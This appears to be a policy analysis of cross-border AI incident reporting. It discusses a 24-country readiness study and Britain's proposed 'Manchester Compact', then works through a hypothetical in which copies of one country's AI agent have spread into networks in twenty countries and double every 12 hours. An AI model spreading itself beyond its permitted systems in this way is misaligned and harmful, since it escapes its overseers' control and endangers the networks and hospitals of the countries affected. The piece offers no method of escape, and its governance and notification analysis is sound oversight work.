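A comparison of 24 countries suggests that most would have trouble handling a warning from abroad. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) scored the countries on 22 indicators and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report lists cross-border exchange of risk information and joint exercises among the clearest gaps.

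Most of the 24 did better on institutions, meaning they had set up bodies to deal with AI. Australia fits that pattern. It had a cyber authority, a cyber coordinator and an AI safety institute, but the email took nine days to reach two of the three.

The study uses only public information and leaves out military AI, so it would miss any confidential understanding between intelligence agencies and may make close allies look less prepared than they are. It is better evidence about what a country without powerful allies can rely on. Its data also end on 31 August, before Australia received OpenAI's email.

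Britain wants to fill part of this gap. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The G20 is an attractive place to start because the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU all belong to it. That membership will also make agreement hard, because the US government opposes anything resembling global governance of AI. Most small states are outside the group, and the G20 has no permanent staff who could relay a warning at night. The compact doesn't exist yet, so nobody can say how fast it would work. It would help country A most if members promised to warn any state their agents had reached,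 including non-members, and named an office to take calls.

### Whom to tell first

Suppose country A knows by morning that copies of its AI agent are running in four allied countries, rival country B and fifteen smaller states. It has a short message ready and has to decide who gets it first.

Most governments would instinctively call their allies first, since allies are the most likely to believe them and help. But each additional recipient could leak the news. If each of the four allies has a 5% chance of leaking it within six hours, the chance that at least one does is about 19%. After a leak, country B would learn from the press that country A's agent is in its networks, and A's later official message would look like an excuse. Even without a leak, if the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, it grows by about 40% during a six-hour head start.

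Telling country B first makes sense if the greatest danger is that it will retaliate by mistake, since waiting a few hours to tell an ally is unlikely to start a war. But when the allies learn that a rival heard about an intruder in their networks before they did, they will wonder what else country A told the rival, and may share less the next time they find something themselves. An ally would also have reason to complain if one of its hospitals lost data during those hours.

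If country A tells all 20 governments at once, the chance of a leak rises to about 64% on the same assumption. But a leak does less harm, because no affected government learns the news from a journalist. It could still alarm the public and show hackers how the agent gets in. Country A can limit both risks by not describing the flaw and by keeping the first message specific and practical, as officials in the European exercises preferred.

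The best order therefore depends more on where the copies are than on which countries are country A's allies. Every government with a copy on its territory, including country B, should get the same short notice at the same time. Allies can have a fuller account within the hour. Countries that the agent doesn't seem to have reached can get country A's list of servers later that day, in case it is incomplete. Country A could reasonably warn one ally shortly before everyone else if that ally hosts nearly all the copies and can switch them off within minutes, because doing so might end the emergency.

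Allies will resent this less if they have agreed to it beforehand. The governments also need to agree on when to go public. In the released Australian messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready. That case involved only one company and one country, and the intruder had left three months earlier. With 20 governments involved, the first leak may determine when they go public, so country A should have a public statement ready before it sends the first notice.
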